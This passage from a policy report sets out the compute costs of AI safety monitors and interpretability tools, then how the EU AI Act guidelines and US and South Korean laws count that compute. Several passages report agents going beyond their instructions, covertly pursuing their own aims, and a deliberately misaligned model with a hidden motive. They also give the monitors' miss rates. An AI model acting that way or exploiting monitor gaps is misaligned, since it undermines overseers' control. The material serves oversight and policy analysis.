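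In a sample of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. If each flagged action then received a written assessment of 500 tokens, the assessments would add an average of about 43 tokens per action. This extra compute mainly reduced interruptions, as the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the first stage missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%.

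Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes auto mode's overhead as a small number of extra tokens per action. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for these tokens, and by August 2026 auto mode was the default for all of its internal use of Claude Code. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, auto mode's monitor blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while the participants caught 13.6%.

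OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) on the release of GPT-6 Astra, published a month later, states that the company monitors all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers for signs that the model is acting against its instructions, "with significant compute cost". It gives no percentage. A similar system for the company's internal use reads complete transcripts, including the chain of thought. The contrast with Anthropic's "small number" of tokens is plausible because OpenAI's monitors read much more text, but neither company has given enough detail for a calculation.

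Some monitors check an agent's work only after it is finished. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how AI companies use models to review transcripts of internal agents and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended such monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Since nobody is waiting for the result, a company can run the checks when its chips would otherwise be idle, which lowers the cost but doesn't change the number of operations.

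A smaller monitor would reduce both. In *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection*, researchers trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to detect agents that covertly pursue their own aims. The trained model detected them better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did with instructions alone.

### Training once and running for a year

Adapting a language model into a monitor takes very little compute, as with reward models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 70,000 prompts. If the prompts averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass over them with the 20-billion-parameter monitor from the earlier example would take 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP (6 × 20 billion × 70 million). Having the 400-billion-parameter main model write the prompts would take another 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly seven times as much as the training.

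The compute needed to run a monitor depends on traffic. The next table shows a year's compute for the main model and for the two monitoring designs worked out above, at three levels of traffic.

| Tokens per day | Main model | Small monitor on everything (5%) | Cascade (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 8.8 × 10^22 |
| 100 billion | 2.9 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^23 |
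| 1 trillion | 2.9 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^24 |

Even at the lowest level, the small monitor uses more compute in its first four hours than it took to write its training prompts and train it on them. The training total is much larger if it includes the pre-training the monitor inherited. Pre-training a 20-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The monitor would take about twelve years to use that much compute at 10 billion tokens a day, or about six weeks at a trillion.

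A monitor that reads its policy, as the Safety Reasoner does, shifts still more of the compute from training to running. An ordinary classifier has to be retrained when its rules change, whereas the Safety Reasoner needs only a new document. But that document is part of the input for every check, so a 2,000-token policy would triple the input for a 1,000-token exchange unless the software cached the policy.

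At a trillion tokens a day, the small monitor uses about 40% as much compute in a year as it would take to train the main model on 15 trillion tokens, but none of the monitor's compute counts toward legal thresholds.

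## How much compute interpretability tools use

Unlike a monitor, an interpretability tool such as a sparse autoencoder uses most of its compute in training, because researchers can train one, study a model with it for a few weeks and never run it on customers' conversations. Training one autoencoder takes very little compute. The total becomes large only when a developer trains hundreds of them or makes them very wide.

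### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers first run the main model over a few billion tokens of text and record its activations at one place in the network, such as the output of a middle layer. Each token produces a list of d numbers, where d is the network's width at that place.

The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, multiplies the d numbers by a table of weights to get M scores, one for each feature in its dictionary, and sets nearly all of them to zero. The second half, the decoder, stores a list of d numbers for each feature. It multiplies each remaining feature's list by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves to bring this sum closer to the original activations while keeping few features active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and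 on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, but work out what each one means after training by reading the passages that activate it.

The encoder and decoder each have about d × M weights, so the autoencoder has about 2dM parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it costs

training compute per token ≈ 12 × d × M

Recording the activations adds 2N per token, or less if the researchers stop the main model at the layer they are recording.

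Suppose the main model has 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, and the autoencoder's dictionary has 65,536 features. Training the autoencoder on 4 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Running the main model over those tokens to record its activations takes 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about five times as much. If the main model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, that training took 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the autoencoder and recording the activations together take 0.02% of that.

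Each dictionary covers one place in the network, and a narrow one misses rarer concepts. Training a dictionary 16 times wider, with about a million features, takes 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP. Training 400 of those takes 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of the main model's training compute.

The recordings add almost nothing to that total if the developer saves them, because one pass over the text can capture every layer. Rerunning the whole main model for each of the 400 autoencoders would take 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or another 7% of the main model's training compute.

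### What published suites used

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a real suite of this size, which Google DeepMind built for its open Gemma 2 models. It has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. They cover every layer of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models, at up to three places per layer, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The narrowest autoencoders have about 16,000 features each and were trained on 4 billion tokens, while the widest have about a million and were trained on 16 billion.

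The Gemma Scope suite took more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the suite took 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP or more. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the suite at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. That model trained on 8 trillion tokens, so 15% is about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is consistent with the GPT-3 comparison.

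Most of this compute went into training several versions of the same autoencoders, which differed in how many features could be active at once. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 autoencoders in all. By the formula, training one autoencoder at each place and width they list would take only about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and training five versions of each would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is nearly the whole reported total, so either they discarded few trial runs or the total leaves them out.

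The 15% figure also depends on what counts as training Gemma 2 9B. The model learned partly by imitating a larger teacher model, and Google DeepMind excludes the compute used to run that teacher. If the teacher had 27 billion parameters and processed all 8 trillion tokens, running it took about as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. Including the compute of this second auxiliary model would cut the interpretability suite's share from 15% to about 8%.

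Saving the recordings took about 20 pebibytes of disk space, which Google DeepMind compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as producing it again. Training the dictionaries was quick compared with training a language model. A dictionary of 131,000 features could process 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

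The successor suite, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the previous suite, and more than a trillion trained parameters. Neither the announcement nor the technical paper gives a figure for compute.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists autoencoders with about 262,000 features for every layer of Gemma 3 27B, the largest model. With 62 layers, three places per layer and two levels of sparsity, that makes 372 autoencoders. If each trained on 8 billion tokens, as most did in the first suite, together they took roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 2% of the 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Gemma 3 27B itself (6 × 27 billion parameters × 14 trillion tokens).

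The true share is higher, because the estimate leaves out the narrower and wider dictionaries, the versions for chat models, and several other kinds of tool. These 372 autoencoders alone would have used nearly as much compute as the entire first suite. Their share is much smaller than that suite's mainly because Gemma 3 27B took about five times as much compute to train as Gemma 2 9B.

### Larger models and more layers

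The formula also shows how the share changes with the main model's size. A standard language model with L layers has roughly 12 × L × d² parameters. Suppose each layer gets one dictionary with r times as many features as the layer has numbers, so that M = r × d. Training all of these dictionaries then takes 12 × L × r × d², or about r × N, FLOP per token. The main model's own training took 6N per token, so

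share ≈ (r / 6) × (S / D)

where S is the number of tokens used to train the dictionaries and D the number used to train the main model. N cancels, so a larger main model does not in itself raise the share. The share rises if larger models need proportionally wider dictionaries or more training tokens for each one.

The table applies the 12dM formula to Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384 and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The suites are hypothetical and the figures exclude recordings.

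| Autoencoders | Features in each | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the model's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 262,000 | 8 billion | 4.1 × 10^20 | 0.001% |
| Every layer | 262,000 | 8 billion | 5.2 × 10^22 | 0.14% |
| Every layer, three places, five versions | 262,000 | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10^23 | 2% |
| One layer | 16.8 million | 40 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.35% |
| Every layer | 16.8 million | 40 billion | 1.7 × 10^25 | 44% |

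Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) have already trained a very wide dictionary, with 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens of activations from a single layer of OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). GPT-4's width is secret, but if it was 12,288, the same as GPT-3's, the formula gives about 10^23 FLOP for training the dictionary, or 0.5% of the roughly 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4's training.

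The real figure was probably lower, because the formula assumes that the software does every multiplication in full. Nearly all the scores are zero, so Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips most of the work for inactive features. Only the encoder's first multiplication still uses the whole dictionary. Their software can cut the compute to as little as a sixth, which would lower the figure in the last row of the table from 44% to about 7%.

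Some newer tools span several layers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* used cross-layer transcoders to follow a model's computation from one step to the next. A transcoder uses features to predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature at one layer can also help predict the outputs of all later layers. In a model with 62 layers, features at the first layer need 62 decoders, those at the second need 61, and so on, for 1,953 in total. Using a separate transcoder for each layer would require only 62 decoders.

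The compute therefore grows with the square of the number of layers unless the software skips inactive features. McDougall and colleagues report that with such software, compute is roughly proportional to the number of layers, though the number of parameters still grows with the square. They also saved training time by starting the multi-layer tools from trained single-layer ones. But they trained transcoders across all layers only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, the multi-layer tools span four layers.

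### What the scaling results establish

Two 2024 studies found that autoencoders get predictably better at rebuilding activations as compute increases. Templeton and colleagues found that their training loss, which combines rebuilding error with a penalty for using many features, fell roughly as a power law with compute. Gao and colleagues found a similar law for rebuilding error alone. They also found that autoencoders needed more features to reach the same error on larger models in the GPT-4 family.

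Dictionaries with more features also need longer training. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before the autoencoder stopped improving grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65. A dictionary with ten times as many features would need about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must eventually break, because each feature would otherwise learn from fewer and fewer examples. They didn't have enough compute to train their largest autoencoder until it stopped improving.

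These results are much weaker evidence of how much compute it would take to understand a frontier model. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct most of the activity and still lose much of the information the model uses. The study also used passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show complex behavior. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to test whether features capture what the model computes.

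The number of useful features that a given amount of compute produces also varies. In the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. In the GPT-4 dictionary, changes to the starting weights and the training objective kept the share of dead features to 7%.

Training may also eventually need far fewer tokens. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B whose decoders trained on about 50 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion in Gemma Scope. The method first gathers activation statistics from 500 million tokens. Running the main model on those tokens would take far more compute than training a 16,000-feature dictionary on 50 million. If such methods work as well on large models, recording activations will account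 for most of the compute, and the width of the dictionary will affect the total less.

### Language models that explain activations

A newer approach trains a language model to describe another model's activations in words. One version, the activation oracle, answers questions about activations it is given. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes one test on a model that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Researchers inserted the model's activations into the oracle's prompt in place of ordinary tokens and asked for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

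Training an oracle takes very little new compute. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, or 65 million tokens, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Training took 10 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on one H200 chip for a model with 70 billion. At the H100's top speed, 10 hours is about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than half the compute for the autoencoder in the earlier example, including its recordings. The oracle also learned to read three layers instead of one.

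But an oracle also inherits compute from the model it reads. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned copy of that model, so the two share the same pre-training. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the example, pre-training took 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 10,000 times the new compute. A sparse autoencoder starts from untrained weights and inherits nothing. As with verifiers, which of the two uses more compute depends on whether inherited compute counts.

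Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, require more training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the main model. The first reads an activation and writes a description of it. The second, which keeps only the main model's earlier layers, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both copies first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately, while the second learns to rebuild it better.

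The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B's natural language autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 GPU-hours. That is at most 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.09% of the model's training compute. Training one of the 262,000-feature autoencoders for the same model would take about 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP, including recording the activations it trains on, so the reinforcement learning took less than four times as much. A suite of 372 autoencoders would take far more than either, but it would cover every layer, while the natural language autoencoder reads only one.

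The tools differ much more in the compute needed to run them. The natural language autoencoder has 27 billion parameters and generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains. This takes 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP, about 500 times as much as the main model used to process the token. Finding the active features with the sparse autoencoder takes about 2.8 × 10^9 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the natural language autoencoder uses. Activation oracles generate shorter answers, but some methods for making them more reliable add to the compute. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes one that samples several answers and keeps only those that agree often enough, which multiplies the compute for generating answers by the number of samples.

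Researchers therefore apply natural language autoencoders to selected tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. When they checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, they read only 50 tokens from each response, which produced about 25,000 tokens of explanation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rules out large-scale monitoring during a model's training with the tool for the same reason. Sparse autoencoders and probes might be able to cover a whole training run.

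Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training natural language autoencoders may become too expensive for frontier models. But Anthropic has trained them for Claude Opus 4.6 and used them in safety audits before releasing that model and Claude Mythos Preview. It hasn't published how much compute this took. The accuracy with which the autoencoders rebuilt activations rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps.

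The extra compute can improve audits. Anthropic asked an AI auditor to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 without access to the model's training data. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the auditor.

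More training compute did not always produce a better explainer, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained natural language autoencoders to answer questions, making them activation oracles. They compared these with oracles first trained on a simpler task, reproducing the text that came just before an activation. The simpler training took less compute, and the resulting oracles often did about as well.

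## What current rules count and leave out

The European Union has published the most detailed official guidance on which compute counts toward a model's total. The guidance excludes compute used to train reward models, run evaluations and, by implication, monitor a model after release. It appears to include compute used to run a reward model during training, although it never mentions that case. California's and South Korea's laws each define training compute in a sentence or two and do not mention auxiliary models.

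### The EU's general rule and its exceptions

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the cumulative computation used to train a model. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, counts computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model.

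The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a broader rule. Developers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", especially any that directly contributes to changing its parameters. The Commission chose a general rule because it thinks training methods are too varied and change too quickly for a complete list.

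The recital's test depends on an activity's purpose, while the Commission's depends on its effect. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, using a classifier's score as part of the reward. The training is not meant to make the chatbot more capable, so it arguably falls outside the recital's description. But it changes the chatbot's parameters, so the Commission expects the developer to count it. The Commission's guidelines contain no exception for safety training.

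They do contain a specific rule for synthetic data. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the developer must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, but counts the compute for all 100 because it needed all of them to find those 10. If Llama 3.1 405B generated the samples and each was 1,000 tokens long, the developer would count 8.1 × 10^16 FLOP instead of the 8.1 × 10^15 for the 10 it kept.

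The guidelines also list examples of compute that developers may leave out. Two concern auxiliary models directly. One is the compute used to train value functions, reward models and other auxiliary models, and the other is the compute used to train the "parent" models that serve as teachers in distillation. Developers may also leave out calculations repeated to save memory and "purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data as well, since they may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

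The remaining exception covers research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as a failed experiment or a project that leads to a more efficient training method. This exception can leave out a lot of compute, probably including the compute used for most of the experiments and failed runs behind Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

The Commission's guidelines don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

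### Running a reward model

The exception for auxiliary models covers only "compute used to train" them, not compute used to run them. Running a reward model can take more compute than the main model itself uses in a step of reinforcement learning. The reward model's scores determine how the main model's parameters change, so this compute contributes to the main model's capabilities and appears to count under the Commission's general rule.

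The rule for synthetic data supports that reading. It counts the forward passes of any model that writes training examples, and a reward model affects training at least as directly. The same reasoning applies to a grader that picks the best 10 of 100 samples. The Commission's example mentions only the compute that generated the samples, but the developer could not have chosen among them without the grader.

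The guidelines seem to distinguish training an auxiliary model from running it. For distillation too, the Commission excludes only the training of the teacher, and if the teacher writes private training data, the forward passes that produce it count. This makes it less likely that the Commission meant to exclude auxiliary models altogether and did not think to mention running them. Still, the exceptions are only examples, and the Commission warns that the list may change, so a developer cannot be certain either way.

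Whether the compute used to run an auxiliary model counts can decide the main model's legal status. Suppose a developer uses 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train a main model, 2 × 10^23 to train a verifier, and 4 × 10^23 to run the verifier during the main model's training. The developer may leave the verifier's training out of the total. If running the verifier counts, the total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and the Act presumes that the main model poses systemic risk. If it doesn't, the total is 9.7 × 10^24 and the presumption does not apply.

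Value functions are harder to count because they usually learn during the same run in which the main model uses them. Suppose a value function and the main model each have N parameters, and the value function processes each token in one forward pass, which is used both to guide the main model and to train the value function. For an answer of T tokens, the main model uses 8NT operations to write the answer and update, and the value function uses another 6NT. The total is 8NT without the value function, 10NT with only its forward pass, and 14NT with all its work. The guidelines exclude the value function's training but do not specify how to treat a forward pass with two uses.

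The Commission accepts both hardware counts and calculations based on the model's design. A hardware count includes the compute used to train the value function, so a developer that uses one has to work out that compute and subtract it, or accept a higher total.

The Commission also expects developers to forecast the cumulative total before pre-training begins, which means predicting how much they will run verifiers months later. If the forecast exceeds 10^25, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, they must track their compute and notify the Commission if the total later crosses the threshold.

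The guidelines accept estimates that developers believe to be accurate to within 30%. For the model in the example, that margin is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in either direction, more than seven times the compute used to run the verifier. The margin is for uncertainty, so it does not entitle developers to leave out compute they know they should count. But an inspector would struggle to show from the total alone that a developer had wrongly omitted a verifier. The list of assumptions that developers must keep with their estimates would be more useful to the inspector.

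For models that do not pose systemic risk, including when it applies the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. Whether a reward model's forward passes contribute "directly" is debatable, because the score is used to calculate the update but the reward model's own operations do not change the main model. The answer could affect small models near the threshold. The Commission examined eight models with roughly a billion parameters each, and their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

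### Verifiers that share parameters with the main model

A developer that builds a model from existing parameters must include the compute used to train them. DeepSeekMath-V2's main model, for example, started as a copy of its verifier. The rule on inherited parameters requires a developer using this approach to include the verifier's earlier training, but the exception for auxiliary training appears to leave it out. That exception applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model".

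The better reading is that the verifier's training counts. That training changed parameters that the main model went on to use, and the Commission specifically includes compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. If it didn't count, a developer could train a model as a verifier, then continue training it as the main model and leave the first stage out of the total.

The same problem arises when one model does both jobs throughout, as DeepSeek-V4 does for some tasks. Excluding the compute used to train it to judge would ignore updates to the parameters the law is concerned with.

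The exception works well if the verifier is a separate copy. In the earlier example, the verifier and the main model are made from copies of one base model. The main model's total includes the compute used to train the base model and the compute used to train the main model further. The 10^24 FLOP used to train the verifier did not update the main model's parameters, so the developer can leave it out. This also avoids counting the base model twice.

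### Evaluations, interpretability tools and monitors

Most interpretability work seems to fall outside the EU total because training a sparse autoencoder means training an auxiliary model, and using it to inspect the main model is diagnostic. Under these rules, even a suite as large as Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope would have added nothing to the main model's total.

The exception for diagnostics does not apply if the tool's output affects training, because it covers only work that does not help enhance the model's capabilities. For example, if a developer rewards a model according to a probe's reading of its activations, running the probe is part of the calculation that changes the model's parameters. Training the probe could still fall under the exception for auxiliary models.

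Red-teaming can also produce training data. Suppose an automated tester generates 100,000 conversations to find weaknesses in a chatbot, and the developer later trains the chatbot on 5,000 of them as private synthetic data. By the Commission's reasoning about discarded samples, the developer might have to count the compute used to generate all 100,000. But if the developer had planned only a test, most of the conversations were never candidates for training, and the guidelines do not address compute whose purpose changes afterwards.

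None of the compute used by a monitor that reads a released model's conversations counts toward the main model's total, because the monitor does not add to the model's capabilities and the recital refers to activities before deployment.

The exclusion is less secure if the developer uses the monitor's labels on conversations in later training, because the monitor then serves the same function as a reward model. The Commission treats further development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release, and expects the company to keep tracking compute throughout. The recital's reference to deployment leaves some doubt about updates to a model already in use, but the guidelines contain no general exception for them.

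### What changed from the draft, and what has changed since

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, published a draft approach in April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The draft did not mention reward models, value functions or any other auxiliary models. It would have counted activities that formed part of training or fed directly into it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method normally includes building a reward model, so the draft could have supported counting both the reward model's training and its use. The final guidelines excluded the training from the count and did not address the use.

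The draft also treated research differently. It excluded work done before the main pre-training run, such as prototypes and small test runs, along with software that improves a model's performance only while the model is in use. The final version excludes research regardless of when it takes place, because it contributes only through what people learn from it. A verifier experiment that fails during reinforcement learning, after pre-training, fits the final exception much better than the draft one.

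The final guidelines also give developers more room for error, with an overall margin of 30%. The draft accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. But the final version asks developers to forecast cumulative compute before starting a run, while the draft asked only for pre-training compute. The study by Erben and colleagues deals with some of the same questions but does not represent the Commission's position.

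Another change affects auxiliary models more than main ones. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the draft set the figure for general-purpose models at about 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. A text-writing verifier trained from scratch with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would exceed the draft figure but not the final one.

The Commission does not appear to have amended the guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but these are probably errors rather than signs of a new version. The Commission published the existing text on 18 July 2025, according to its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and Mayer Brown gives the same 10^23 FLOP figure as that text.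 An April 2026 copy of another Commission page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, also mentions no amendment.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes that Mayer Brown lists mostly concern deadlines and high-risk systems, and none affects how developers count compute. The AI Office has also published answers to common questions about general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the answers cover the compute threshold and models that another company has modified.

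The 10^25 threshold may still change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

Developers may settle some unclear cases privately with regulators. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the AI Office prefers to check compliance through technical discussions with companies, keeping its formal powers in reserve. In such a discussion, a company could agree on how to treat its reward models without other developers learning the answer.

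### American and South Korean laws

California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes compute for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition does not mention reward models, synthetic data, distillation or evaluations.

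The reference to reinforcement learning matters most for auxiliary models. Scoring answers is a necessary step in reinforcement learning, so its compute could reasonably include a verifier's forward passes. It could also include the training of a value function, which happens in the same run, although the EU guidelines exclude it. It is less clear whether to count the training of a reward model that was trained months earlier. One developer could count it as preparation for reinforcement learning, while another could exclude it as the training of a different model.

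SB 53 also doesn't specify whether generating synthetic data counts. If a developer generates examples and then fine-tunes a model on them, the fine-tuning counts, but the generation may not. The case for excluding evaluations is clearer, because testing a finished model neither trains nor modifies it. California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions each year and recommend changes to the legislature, which gives the state a way to address these cases.

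New York's legislature treated teacher models differently in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as any model distilled from one of these using more than $5 million of compute. A student model could therefore be covered because of its teacher, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. The definition did not mention reward models, verifiers or monitors.

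Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 is another state law on large developers of frontier models. Wording like California's would leave the same main uncertainty about whether computation "for" reinforcement learning includes every model that takes part in it.

Two federal measures used the same figure but no longer apply. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. It did not define which operations counted as training. It also required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Whether to count auxiliary models was not an issue for clusters, because a cluster's capacity is the same whether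 it trains a main model or runs a verifier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In the same month, the outgoing administration had issued export rules that restricted sending a model's unpublished parameters abroad if training it took more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rules. Neither measure now determines whether a developer must count a verifier's compute.

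South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training computation reaches a level set by decree. The government set that level at 10^26 FLOP and added other conditions that a system must also meet. The Act's basic wording does not distinguish pre-training from later stages, or a main model's compute from that of its reward model.

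It also refers to AI systems, where the EU and California refer to models. A chatbot on sale may combine a main model with a monitor that checks every answer. If both are parts of one system, its total could arguably include the training compute of both, even though the monitor's training never changed the main model. That is the opposite of the EU's approach. But this is only a possible reading of "system", and a regulator could equally well apply the figure to the main model alone.

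### When an auxiliary model is covered itself

An auxiliary model whose compute does not count toward the main model's total may still carry legal duties. In the EU, this depends first on whether it is a general-purpose model. A model that generates text and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train usually is one, unless it performs only a narrow set of tasks well. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech. It generates text and used ten times the threshold compute, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it can do competently.

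A verifier trained from scratch with 10^24 FLOP to find errors in proofs could be in the same position. The case for excluding traditional reward models and sparse autoencoders is even stronger, because they don't generate language at all.

A monitor made from a frontier model may not count as narrow, because fine-tuning does not necessarily remove its other abilities. The Commission's examples depend on what a model can competently do, so a monitor that can still write software and answer questions about history is not narrow just because its owner uses it only to flag harmful messages. The case for treating it as narrow is much stronger if the developer has replaced the part that generates text with one that outputs a score.

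The rule on inherited parameters also gives such a monitor a very large compute total. Suppose a company builds a monitor by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 70 million tokens of harmful and harmless conversations. The fine-tuning takes about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, but the monitor's total also includes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama. That puts the monitor well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold on compute alone.

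The company would still not take on a frontier developer's duties. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 75,000 times the compute used to make the monitor. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original total, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still far more than the monitor took.

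When the company that built a frontier model develops it further from the same large pre-training run, the Commission treats that work as part of one model's life. A monitor the company makes this way would therefore usually count as the same model and need no separate notification. The company's existing duties to assess and reduce systemic risks would extend to the monitor, and the model's documentation should cover it. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI fine-tuned from its own gpt-oss models, would fall under this approach.

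The April draft would instead have treated a company's modification of its own model as a distinct model with systemic risk if the modification took more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Hardly any monitor would reach that threshold, but a reward model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning might.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines as assigning the original model's compute to smaller versions made by distillation. Yet the guidelines let the developer of a student model leave out the compute used to train its teacher. These two positions can be consistent if the same company made both models, because the Commission may regard the student as part of the same model as its teacher, even if the student's own total is small. A small monitor distilled from its maker's frontier model could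 be covered for that reason. If the monitor also had a large pre-training run of its own, the maker could argue that it was a new model with a separate total.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A reward model that a company uses to train a chatbot and then deletes seems to fit this exclusion, as does an activation oracle that only the research team uses.

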